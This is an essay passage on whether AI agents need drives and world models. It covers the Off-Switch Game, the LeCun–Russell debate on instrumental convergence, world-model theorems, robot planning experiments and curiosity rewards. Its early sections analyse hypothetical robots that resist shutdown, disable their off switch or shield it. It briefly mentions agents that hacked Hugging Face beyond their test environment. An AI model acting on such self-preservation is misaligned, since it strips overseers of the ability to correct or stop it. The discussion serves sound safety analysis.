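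Russell's remedy is to make the robot unsure what people want. He and his colleagues analysed this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), where a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and give a person the chance to switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the coffee is worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −10, perhaps because the doctor has forbidden it. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If the robot waits, and the person stops it exactly when the coffee would be bad, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The robot then has a reason to leave the switch alone, because the person knows whether the coffee would be bad and the robot doesn't.

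Whether waiting is better than acting at once depends on the person's judgement. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 10e, so it is better only if e is below 30%. If the robot becomes 99% sure that the coffee is good, the limit falls to 1%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that if the robot treats a shutdown as a random event, like a lightning strike, waiting is never better than the best alternative. They give an example where the robot should not defer: a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. The remedy works without a built-in urge to obey, but only while the robot remains uncertain and believes that people know better.

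### The 2019 exchange

In September 2019, LeCun shared "Don't Fear the Terminator" on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the argument that followed in the comments. Elliot Olds objected that a machine told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because it would interfere with that goal. Russell added that it is "trivial" to construct a Markov decision process in which the only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. In this version, pressing the button carries no penalty, so the best policy includes pressing it, however small the risk of shutdown. Russell said that this required no hatred, emotions or survival instinct.

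LeCun first replied that the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and people can then turn it off. This is true of the single trip above, but by then the robot may already have disabled the switch. Nobody in the thread pursued the point. In 2012, Bostrom had discussed a harder case, in which a machine has to make exactly 32 paperclips. It might then keep counting them and gathering resources for more checks, because each check makes it slightly more certain of success. He noted that it would do this only if checking had no downside for it, so even a small penalty for using time or energy could make it stop. Bounded tasks are therefore safer, but many jobs people want machines to do, such as keeping an office supplied with coffee, have no natural end.

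LeCun put more weight on safeguard terms in the objective. He said one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without them, and compared it to building a car without brakes. He also claimed that instrumental goals are much weaker than hard-wired ones. The AI researcher Francesca Rossi agreed that nobody should build a coffee robot without priorities that rank human life above coffee, though she called aligning machines with human values a research challenge. Richard Mallah replied that there are too many caveats to write down and that companies have strong reasons to sell machines before they are safe enough. Russell answered that people build machines with the wrong objectives "all the time", such as social media systems that maximise clicks. He saw no hope of working out the right objective in advance and installing it.

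Later work supports Russell on one point. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon studied shutdown commands in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports their finding that, on an ordinary scale of utility, a large enough reward for the task would outweigh any finite penalty for disobeying a shutdown command. To rule this out, the designer has to give the command absolute priority, so that the machine considers the task only when choosing between options that obey. A safeguard can therefore be simple to state but require a different kind of objective from the weighted sum in LeCun's architecture. Absolute priority has its own risks, because obeying could leave the machine in an unsafe state, as when a car stops dead in the fast lane.

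*Fetch The Coffee!*, a response to the debate, offers a stronger version of LeCun's claim that nobody would choose such a "moronic" objective. It distinguishes a simple machine programmed only to carry coffee from a general servant that can follow any request. To understand "fetch the coffee", the servant must work out whose coffee it is, and must know that it should not freeze the coffee to avoid spills and that downloading a picture of a cup does not count. It would be odd for such a machine to get all this right and still think it was fine to kill someone on the way. General intelligence might therefore provide some safeguards without anyone having to add them separately.

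Commenters replied that understanding a request is different from caring about it. A machine whose real objective was to satisfy as many requests as possible could understand people perfectly and still decide to breed creatures that made easy requests. The stronger version is persuasive about misunderstandings, but much less reassuring about a machine that understands what people mean and has some other objective.

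LeCun also said that designers could add new terms whenever a machine behaved badly. He thought machines would be easier to correct than people, who need education and laws, because engineers can change a machine's firmware directly. But that is easy only if the machine doesn't interfere, and Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to resist any change that would make it play less chess.

Facebook, where LeCun then worked, became the test case. He said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. He said the company had reset the objective, but the system was still part of a company that maximised profit, and nobody could switch that off. LeCun found the story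 "unremarkable", since societies constantly revise incentives when they see bad effects. The example supports Russell's claim that intelligent people install bad objectives in powerful systems, and LeCun's that they can correct them. But Facebook's system did not resist correction, so the example is little evidence of whether people could correct a system that did.

LeCun expected people to have other defences if safeguards failed. He said that even a very intelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person. People could also build a second machine solely to neutralise the first. He claimed that the second machine would always win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones. Zador similarly suggested armed "protector robots". Russell called this solution "terrifying". Bengio took Russell to mean that the defenders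 could also have bad objectives, and weapons as well. LeCun answered that the defenders would be more like police than soldiers, with authority only over machines.

LeCun then suggested that equally powerful AI could set the objectives of other AI. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images and another, the discriminator, judges whether they look real. Bengio replied that learned judges tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a fixed discriminator ends up producing only one kind of output. Defensive machines could still be useful, but someone has to choose their objectives too.

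Zador questioned whether harming people was a natural solution. He argued that a robot that was not all-powerful would risk retaliation, and an all-powerful one would have countless other options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. He compared killing the human to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but not a solution many people would choose. Russell answered that killing the human was optimal in the problem as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off is also something to avoid.

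Zador's point about retaliation is a good one. In the one-trip example, if attacking someone had a 10% chance of ending the delivery, the robot would do better to leave the switch alone. But this deterrent protects people only while they can retaliate effectively. Zador also concedes Russell's main claim with his force field example, since a robot that builds one has acquired self-preservation as an instrumental goal, even though it hurts nobody.

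LeCun also objected that almost no AI system of the time was autonomous. Engineers trained nearly all of them in advance, and the systems then carried out their tasks without using the objective. He said that until someone had a design for a machine that could invent new strategies in the real world, the debate was like arguing about the sex of angels. Russell replied that a future system better at achieving the wrong objective would be a problem, and that people could see this without knowing how it would do so. LeCun's objection is weaker now, because the agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 invented strategies outside their test environment.

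### How far apart they were

Bengio, who moderated much of the discussion, thought the dispute came down to whether people can handle machines whose objectives don't quite match human values. He wasn't sure they could, but thought it reasonable to expect them to learn. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to humanity's existence. He also worried that one greedy or careless person could release a dangerous machine even if others knew how to build safe ones.

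LeCun thought they all agreed that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they also agreed that people should be able to train minor parts of the objectives through simple interaction, as parents do with children. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad objective that nobody could change. Bengio answered that smarter agents can exploit flaws in their objectives more easily and do more damage, which leaves less time to react. This is probably the main disagreement, because LeCun's plan to correct mistakes as they appear works only if people survive the early mistakes and the machine still accepts corrections.

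Bengio has since moved closer to Russell's view. In 2025, he and his colleagues gave instrumental goals as the main reason to expect self-preservation in AI agents. They added that some people might deliberately build it in, because they would be happy to see AI replace humanity or because they want a more human-like companion.

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who was trying to prove that instrumental convergence exists at the time of the debate, later called the debate "really, really confused". In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, he faulted LeCun and Zador for inferring from AI's different origin that it would lack a survival instinct. He thought they were right to ask why an objective that people choose must reward seeking power. But he thought both sides needed to specify the environment and the objectives a machine was likely to have. They could then discuss how likely it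 was that seeking power would be the best policy, or that training would produce a machine that sought it. His later theorems about power-seeking address the first of these two questions.

Turner has also cautioned against his own earlier view that a reward function specifies a machine's goal. He now thinks that reward mostly shapes which internal mechanisms develop during training, and that the resulting machine need not try to get reward at all. If he is right, training a robot to deliver coffee would not guarantee that it calculates like Russell's robot. But the kind of planner LeCun proposes does search for the actions that score best on its objective, so Russell's argument applies more directly to LeCun's design than to the language models he wants to replace.

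## Whether flexible behaviour comes from the world model

A robot that can go to the kitchen on one request and the front door on the next seems to need some knowledge of the building. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *General agents need world models*) proves that any agent that does well enough on enough multi-step goals has a model of its environment, whether or not anyone built one in. An outsider could recover the model just by giving the agent different goals and watching its first move for each one.

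### The theorem

A goal-conditioned policy is a policy that also takes the goal as an input, so it can cover many goals. Two numbers describe how good such an agent is:

- The goal depth, n, is the largest number of subgoals in a row that the agent can handle. "Go to the kitchen, start the dishwasher, return to the charger" has a depth of 3.
- The failure rate, δ, is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

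The proof uses a kind of bet. Suppose the kitchen door opens on nine pushes out of ten, and an outsider wants to learn this from the robot's behaviour alone. The outsider gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can move left and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times, or move right and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens more than k times. The robot can't change the odds once it has started, so its first move shows which alternative it is betting on. The outsider repeats the test with larger values of k until the robot changes its first move.

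| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | Right |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | Right |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |

The robot switches at 9 out of 10, so the outsider estimates that a push works about 90% of the time. This method doesn't require a perfect robot. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 may bet on the less likely alternative only if that alternative is at least 90% as likely as the other, and the two are not that close in any row of the table. Even a robot with a failure rate of 0.4 would have to switch at the same point. The outsider can build a complete model by asking similar questions about every state, action and result.

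If P is the true probability of a result and P̂ is the outsider's estimate, the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Each push takes two subgoals, one for getting to the door and pushing it and one for the result. The first move takes one more, so a goal with 25 pushes has a depth of 51. If the result has a probability of 0.5 and the agent has a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 at that depth and at most about 0.05 at depth 201, which allows 100 pushes. These limits are close to the typical error of someone who pushed the door 25 or 100 times and counted the results.

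A fairly incompetent agent can also reveal an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. With a failure rate of 0.9, the agent would need a goal depth of 1,801 to bring the limit on the error down to the same 0.05. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If something happens 1% of the time, the error at depth 201 can be as large as 1%, even with a failure rate of 0.1. An agent could therefore do its job well with a model that contains almost no information about rare accidents.

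The result is different for an agent that looks only one step ahead. To choose well, it needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that is. A robot might learn that pushing a door works better than waiting without learning whether pushing works nine times in ten or two times in ten. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can extract any limits on the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if every choice is optimal.

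### Brooks and the world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks is the main historical opponent of world models. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), he argued that the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues summarise his view as saying that all intelligent behaviour can come from a loop of sensing and acting, without the agent learning explicit representations. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that turns round when it bumps into a chair doesn't need to remember where the chairs are, because it can detect them on contact.

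The one-step result supports Brooks for behaviour like this. But in the door example, the robot has to choose its first move before it has pushed the door. It can sense whether the door is open now, but not how many of the next ten pushes will work. If Brooks meant that a capable agent needs no knowledge of how the world behaves, the theorem shows that he was wrong for goals that require this kind of foresight.

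He may still have been right about how to build one. Richens and colleagues accept that engineers have trained agents to do a wide range of tasks without an explicit world model. The theorem implies only that such an agent, if it is general enough, must have learned a model implicitly. It shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The dispute is then about whether it is better engineering to build the model as a separate part or to let it develop inside the policy.

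### The experiment and the assumptions

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure on simulated agents. The environment had 20 states and 5 actions, with randomly generated transition probabilities, and the agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps in it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the procedure still worked. With goals up to depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least training and 0.034 for those with the most.

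But these agents had an explicit model and used it to choose their actions. The experiment shows that an outsider can recover an agent's model from its behaviour alone. It does not test the more surprising part of the theorem, that an agent built without a model will acquire one if it becomes general enough.

The proof also makes strong assumptions about the environment. It assumes that the agent can observe its state completely, that the transition probabilities never change, that there are finitely many states, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The last condition excludes any world in which a robot can permanently break a jug. The theorem covers only new goals in a familiar world. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that adapting to changes in the world itself requires a causal model, which is a stronger requirement.

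*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) later removed some of these restrictions. It requires only a low average failure rate, so an agent may do badly on some goals. It also allows agents that choose partly at random and agents that can't see everything. Suppose a cleaner locks the kitchen door on some days, and the robot sees this happen. An hour later, its camera shows the same closed door every day. If its memory doesn't distinguish the two kinds of day, it must choose the same way on both, and it will often be wrong on one of them. To keep its failure rate low, an agent that can't see everything must therefore remember whatever matters for prediction.

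The model is harder to extract in this setting. A simple bet on whether the door will open shows only whether the agent's behaviour favours yes or no. Nayebi recovers the probability by having the agent choose between betting on the door and betting on a lottery with known odds, and then varying the odds. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. Such agents still have to learn about their environment, though the model an outsider can extract from them is less accurate.

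One of Nayebi's theorems shows that if the best choice depends on a hidden condition, such as whether a building is open to visitors, a competent agent has to keep track of that condition. Nayebi compares the internal variables that do this to the emotional and homeostatic signals that influence an animal's behaviour across many tasks. Hunger resembles these variables in carrying information from one task to the next, but it also makes some states better than others, which a record of whether the building is open does not do. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect lasting internal states in a capable agent, but those states need not be drives.

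None of these theorems explains where goals come from, because the goal is always an input. Richens and colleagues show this by comparing their procedure with two older ones. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a model, and their own procedure derives the model from a policy and known goals. A hungry rat and a robot that reads typed instructions would both need a model to do well, so LeCun and Damasio could both accept the theorem.

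It also implies only that a flexible agent must have a model, not that an agent with a model will be flexible. Such an agent might plan badly or be unable to take on a new goal. Whether a model and a supplied goal are enough for flexible behaviour has to be tested on working systems.

### Robots that plan towards a picture

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), by LeCun and his colleagues at Meta, applies part of his design to a robot arm. The researchers trained the world model in two stages. They first trained an encoder on over a million hours of internet video and a million images, using joint embedding prediction. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, so that it learned how the arm's movements change the latent state. They did not use labels for the arm's task, success or reward.

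A user gives the arm a task by showing the system a picture of the desired result. The system then runs LeCun's planning cycle with a different kind of search. It samples many sequences of movements, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the goal picture in latent space, and samples new sequences similar to them. It repeats this several times before the arm first moves.

The objective contains only the distance to the goal picture, with no term for curiosity, energy or self-protection. The main built-in restriction is a limit of about 13 cm on each movement, because the model was trained on few larger ones.

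Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the robot videos. In three reaching tasks, it brought the end of the arm to within 4 cm of the right position. It could also grasp objects, carry them and put them somewhere else. For this last task, however, people did some of the planning. They supplied two extra pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and the system switched between the pictures on a fixed schedule. The system was also slow. It took about 16 seconds to plan each action, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), though planning by generating video took about 4 minutes.

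Later researchers got rid of the extra pictures. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that worked at more than one level moved objects and opened and closed drawers on a real robot, given only a picture of the final result. An ordinary planner with the same kind of low-level model and the same training data failed. LeCun described this type of planning as largely unsolved in 2022, although opening a drawer requires much simpler planning than a trip to Paris.

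Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, scaled up the world model. They trained it on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, and their largest model has 8 billion parameters. For comparison, they also tested two vision-language-action models, which take an instruction in words and go directly from camera images to movements without searching through a world model. The success rates on a real robot arm were:

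| System | Form of the goal | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | Words | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Words | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The vision-language-action models did best on the hardest task and badly on the easier ones. Zholus and colleagues suspect that this is because their training data consists mostly of pick-and-place tasks and rarely includes words like "lift". If so, the comparison shows an advantage of planning with a model, because the planner doesn't need examples labelled with a task's name as long as it can predict the effects of its movements. But on the task best covered by their training data, the vision-language-action models were about one and a half to two times as successful as the planner. The systems also differed in their training and in how they received goals, so the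 researchers present the figures as context and not as a direct comparison.

Their simulations provide better evidence about what the world model contributes. They trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time and gave them the same kind of planner and goal. New abilities appeared as the amount of computation in training increased:

| Ability in simulated kitchens | Arithmetic operations in training |
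|---|---|
| Moving the arm to a position | About 10²⁰ |
| Moving it while holding an object | About 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Getting round an obstacle | About 10²¹ |
| Pushing an object towards a target | About 10²² |

With the smaller models, the arm got stuck on the wrong side of the obstacle. The better models were given no new objective and weren't taught the task, so the improvement came from better predictions. Size alone was not enough, because small models often beat large ones at getting round the obstacle when the researchers trained them to predict only two steps ahead. Performance clearly improved with computation after they trained the models to predict ten steps ahead.

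How the model represents a scene also affects the success rate. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), whose model represents a scene as a set of objects, reports an 86.1% success rate across four kinds of robot-arm task, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of Meta's model. On object-placing tasks, the rates were 76.7% and zero.

Other experiments keep the world model fixed and change the rest of the system. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, used a simulated task in which an agent has to go through a doorway to reach a goal in another room. In the longer version of the task, with one of their two world models, the success rates were:

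| Planner | How it scores the predicted result | Success | Predicted sequences per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sampling | Distance in latent space | 13.3% | 9,000 |
| Standard sampling | Learned critic | 73.0% | 9,000 |
| Learned planner | Learned critic | 99.3% | 9 |

The model's knowledge of the two rooms was the same in every row. Most of the improvement came from replacing distance in latent space with a critic. The rest came from a planner that had learned to improve plans, which also needed a thousand times fewer predictions. So a good world model makes flexible behaviour possible, but how flexibly the machine behaves depends heavily on the planner and the scoring.

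Overall, the robot experiments support LeCun's view that a machine with no drives of its own can pursue new goals using a learned model and a supplied objective, but only for a narrow range of behaviour. The tasks take minutes at most and happen mainly on tables and in simulated kitchens, and a person supplies every goal. Even the largest RoboJEPA model failed in nearly three-quarters of its real pick-and-place attempts.

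### Dreamer and goals learned in training

Some agents have a good world model and still can't take a new goal from a user. Dreamer, a family of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learns a model that predicts what will happen and how much reward will follow. It then trains a policy on experience imagined with that model. Sommer and Schilling point out that Dreamer uses only the policy when it acts and does not plan through its model.

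A learned reward is tied to its task, and Mylonas and Spyropoulos note that the agent's policy and its estimates of future reward are tied to that task too. Suppose a Dreamer robot has learned to reach the kitchen, and its owner now wants it to go to the front door. It could keep its knowledge of corridors and doors, but it would need a new source of reward and more practice, at least in imagination. A robot using V-JEPA 2 would need only a picture of the new goal.

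The difference is that Dreamer's goal shapes its policy during training, while V-JEPA 2 receives its goal afterwards. An engineer could make a Dreamer-type policy more flexible by training it on many goals and giving it the current goal as an input, which would make it a goal-conditioned policy like those in the theorem. Its flexibility would then depend on the range of goals in training, a limit shared by the fast mode in LeCun's architecture.

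### Language-model agents

The most flexible AI agents today are language-model agents, in which one network usually does the predicting, planning and judging. They have neither Dreamer's explicit world model nor LeCun's cost module. An agent may write out a plan, run a program, read the error message and revise the plan. The user states the goal in ordinary words and can change it by typing a different request.

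METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures these agents by their "time horizon". An agent with a time horizon of one hour completes, half the time, tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that it is doubling about every 3.6 months on a set of mostly software tasks. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers METR can check.

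This is strong evidence against the claim that a machine needs separate modules to act flexibly over long periods, at least when it works with software. A task that takes a skilled person 27 hours has many steps, and the agent must handle results that nobody could have listed in its instructions. The evidence is also hard to reconcile with LeCun's 2024 view that language models are not good at planning.

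METR's result is not evidence against the need for a world model. An agent that couldn't predict what a change to a program would do would struggle to finish a 27-hour programming task. The theorem by Richens and colleagues suggests that a sufficiently general agent must contain such knowledge, but it doesn't strictly apply to METR's result. METR measures success on a sample of tasks, whereas the theorem assumes a limit on failure across a whole family of goals in a small, unchanging environment. Nayebi's version is closer to METR's measure because it uses averages, but it covers only the kinds of prediction that the chosen tasks test.

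The claim could become impossible to refute if "world model" is defined too loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for many different things, and that even a policy can count as containing a world model implicitly. If every successful agent has a world model by definition, an agent's success isn't evidence that world models matter. The extraction procedure avoids this problem because it produces specific probabilities, which an outsider can compare with the real ones. So far, though, Richens and colleagues have tested it in an environment with 20 states, and they leave larger-scale versions to future research.

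The case for an explicit world model is stronger in robotics. Mistakes there can be expensive, recordings of robots are much scarcer than text, and the vision-language-action models in the RoboJEPA comparison had trouble even lifting an object. Engineers can also combine a world model with a language model. *World Action Planner* (2026) describes an agent, based on a vision-language model, that controls a real robot and uses an explicit world model to predict what the cameras would show. The researchers adapted the world model to the robot using only ten recordings, all of failed attempts. It could then predict what successfully placing a can would look like, even for a purple can that was not in those recordings.

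## Whether a model can be learned and used without drives

In the robot experiments, people supplied both the goals and the recordings from which the models learned. Hull thought animals need drives both to learn and to act. These are separate claims, and the evidence leads to different conclusions about them.

### Latent learning in rats

Tolman and his colleague C. H. Honzik published the classic experiment on learning without reward in 1930. Three groups of rats ran a difficult maze, and Ormrod (2008), in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, describes how their average number of wrong turns changed:

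| Group | Food at the end of the maze | Wrong turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every day | Fell as training went on |
| 2 | Never | Fell somewhat |
| 3 | From day 11 | Fell somewhat at first, then dropped to group 1's level and below it |

Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that each rat had one run a day and that group 3, after a single meal, did as well on day 12 as group 1. If the rats had needed food in order to learn, group 3 should have improved after day 11 about as gradually as group 1 did at the start. Tolman concluded that the group 3 rats had been learning the maze all along but had no reason to show it. Psychologists call this latent learning.

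Textbooks often make the result sound more decisive than it is. Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 of them in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* and identified persistent errors, including the claim that these experiments prove reward is unnecessary for learning. One reason for doubt is that even group 2 improved. Perhaps finishing a run was slightly rewarding because it meant returning to the home cage. Hull's 1949 equation could then explain the sudden jump. The small reward would slowly have built up H, the strength of the habit, and the food on day 11 would have raised K. Because the factors multiply, performance would have improved at once. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* reports that the design of the unrewarded runs significantly affects how rats learn once food arrives.

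Tolman and Honzik took away the food, but Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* labels all three groups of rats as hungry, so the experiment can't show what a rat without drives would learn. In 1952, A. W. Bendig came closer by training rats that were not hungry to escape from a water maze with food in it, then testing them when they were hungry. The more often they had been through the maze, the faster they learned where the food was. They had learned about the food without being hungry, but they still had a drive to escape the water.

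Tolman later tested whether rats learn a map or only a series of turns, but attempts to replicate his result have mostly failed. In 1946 he and two colleagues blocked the alley that had led to food and offered the rats 18 others. The rats most often chose one that seemed to be a shortcut to the food. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a 2026 meta-analysis, covers 46 replication attempts, only a few of which succeeded. In the rest, the rats had no preference or chose the outer alleys or those next to the old route. The meta-analysis does not challenge the wider case for cognitive maps, which is supported by other evidence.

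Something also had to make the rats explore an empty maze. The usual explanation is curiosity, but *Curiosity shapes spatial exploration and cognitive map formation in humans* notes that this is hard to test in animals because researchers often treat exploration itself as the sign of curiosity. *To know or not to know* describes an emerging view in psychology that curiosity helps an agent build a more accurate world model. If that is right, latent learning still depends on a drive, even though it doesn't need food.

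### Learning from video

A machine does not need to explore if it can learn from data others have collected. Meta's V-JEPA 2 was trained mostly on internet video, with an objective that rewarded only good predictions. This is cleaner evidence than Tolman's because the researchers wrote the whole objective, so they can rule out motives such as hunger or a wish to return to the cage. A system can therefore learn a world model without having any drives.

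The people who filmed the videos had drives, as did the people who wrote the text that trains language models. They pointed their cameras at things that interested them. Video also doesn't show a robot what its own movements will do, so V-JEPA 2 needed recordings of a robot arm as well. These limits matter most in places that nobody has recorded. A robot in a collapsed building has to choose where to look next, and a model that only predicts gives it no basis for choosing.

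### Curiosity rewards and the noisy TV

Engineers can fill this gap with intrinsic motivation, a reward that a system generates for itself without an outside task. In the simplest version, the agent earns a reward for being surprised:

reward = ‖predicted next state − actual next state‖²

Training reduces the world model's prediction errors, while the agent looks for places where those errors are still large. Once the model can predict a corridor well, for example, the agent gets little reward for exploring it and moves on to the kitchen.

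Santana, Costa and Colombini (2023), in *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning*, trained agents this way on 18 Atari games. The agents learned complex behaviour without a reward function designed for each game, and in many cases they outperformed earlier methods. Santana and colleagues also describe a 2018 experiment by Haber and colleagues, in which a second network learned to predict the world model's errors so that the agent could seek them out. The agent learned to control its own motion, pay selective attention and interact with objects, and these abilities appeared in stages, as they do in babies.

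Surprise is a poor guide to exploration when something is random. If a television in the corridor shows static, no model can predict the next frame, so the prediction error never goes away and a robot that seeks surprise may watch forever. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

Pathak and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in 2017. They trained the agent to work out which action it took from the views before and after, and measured surprise only in the features that help with this. Static on a television across the room then doesn't count as surprising, because the agent's actions don't affect it. But if the agent holds a remote control that switches to a random channel, its own action produces the unpredictable picture, and the problem comes back.

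A better remedy is to train several models and reward the agent for reaching states where their predictions disagree. In a made-up example, three models each predict a number between 0 and 1. For a new door, the number is 1 if a push opens it, and a push always does. For the television, the number is the brightness of one dot, which is randomly 0 or 1.

| Situation | The three predictions | Average squared error | Disagreement (variance) |
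|---|---|---|---|
| Door, at first | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Door, after practice | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Television, at first | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Television, after practice | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

At first, the models disagree about the static just as they do about anything unfamiliar, so a robot that seeks disagreement will watch the television for a while too. With more data, all three models arrive at the same best guess about the static. Their predictions are still wrong for each frame, but they no longer disagree, so the robot leaves. The robot can also calculate disagreement before it acts, which lets it use its world model to plan a trip to the places where its models disagree most.

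### Comparing 24 signals

Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, ran the largest comparison of such rewards so far. They tested 24, in three families:

- Nine curiosity signals reward prediction error, uncertainty or progress in learning.
- Four entropy signals reward visits to states unlike those the agent has seen before, even if it could have predicted them.
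- Eleven competency signals reward the agent for having reliable control over what happens, for example by learning skills with clearly different results.

All the agents used the Dreamer design. The researchers let each signal affect the model only through the experience it led the agent to collect. Task rewards did not influence the model during this stage. The researchers also tried three ways of training the model's summaries. One reconstructed the observation, and the other two worked only in latent space, as LeCun's JEPA does.

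Keller and colleagues judged a model by how well a policy could later use it to learn tasks. In the "zero-shot" test, a new policy learned a task inside the finished model, without practising the task in the environment. In the "few-shot" test, the researchers kept the model and the stored experience, started the policy from scratch and allowed a limited amount of practice in the environment, during which the model could keep learning. The tests used simulated bodies that had to balance or move, a robot arm in a simulated kitchen, and Craftax, a game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools.

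Curiosity signals did best overall, particularly in models that reconstructed their observations. On a scale where the best of the 24 signals in a test scores 100 and the worst scores 0, the top four curiosity signals averaged 83, compared with 65 for entropy and 53 for competency. In the zero-shot test on simulated bodies, many signals led to policies as good as those of an agent trained on the task itself. In Craftax, which was much harder, the best signal reached 51% of the score of a task-trained agent, and many of the entropy and competency signals did no better than moving at random.

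More complicated signals were often no improvement on simple ones. For the few-shot test, Keller and colleagues report average gains over an agent that learned the task from scratch, as a percentage of the full task-trained score:

| Signal | What it rewards | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RL (entropy) | States far from earlier ones, in a learned summary | 25.8% |
| Never Give Up (curiosity) | States that are new both in this episode and over the agent's lifetime | 23.8% |
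| Disagreement (curiosity) | States where five models' predictions differ | 19.8% |
| Vanilla Curiosity | One model's prediction error | 17.7% |
| APT variant (entropy) | States far from earlier ones, in a different summary | −1.7% |

Proto-RL has the highest average here, but its family came second, so the winner depends partly on whether one ranks single methods or families. Plain prediction error did nearly as well as disagreement, but Keller and colleagues did not include a test like the noisy TV, where the difference between the two should matter most.

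The most striking result came from Never Give Up in Craftax. Its curious agent first explored for 5 million steps. After another 500,000 steps of practice at the game, it scored 15.8, against 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. The second agent needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up, so the curious agent used more experience in total. Curiosity of this kind reduces total experience only if the machine reuses the model for several tasks.

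These results support a limited case for drives. When an agent has to collect its own experience, a built-in signal can produce a much better model than random movement. The signal doesn't have to be related to survival, and a bad one may not help at all.

### Whether the curiosity stays

Curiosity that an engineer uses only in training need not leave a drive in the finished system. In Keller and colleagues' design, one policy explores and a separate one does tasks, and only the exploring policy receives the curiosity reward. An engineer can delete the exploring policy and keep the world model, which will make the same predictions as before. The drive still affects what the system knows, because the model will be most accurate about the places that curiosity led the agent to visit.

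Other designs would keep more of the curiosity after training. Some earlier researchers started from the exploring policy and trained it further on the task, so habits of exploration could survive. LeCun's fixed intrinsic cost would make curiosity a permanent drive. He has reason to do this, because a robot that meets new situations throughout its working life has to keep learning. But a permanently curious robot might open a valve just to find out what happens. Whether a machine needs curiosity after training therefore depends on whether it has to keep finding things out for itself.

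### Goals and habits

The evidence on use comes mostly from experiments that change how much an animal wants something and then watch what it does with knowledge it already has. One method is outcome devaluation, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used around 1980:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets unattractive, for instance by giving the rat a drug that makes it ill after eating them.
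3. The lever comes back, but pressing it no longer produces anything, so the rat can't learn from new results.

A rat that presses because it expects and wants pellets should now press less from the start, while one that presses out of habit should carry on as before. After moderate training, rats press less. After very long training, they tend to carry on, even though they would refuse the pellets.

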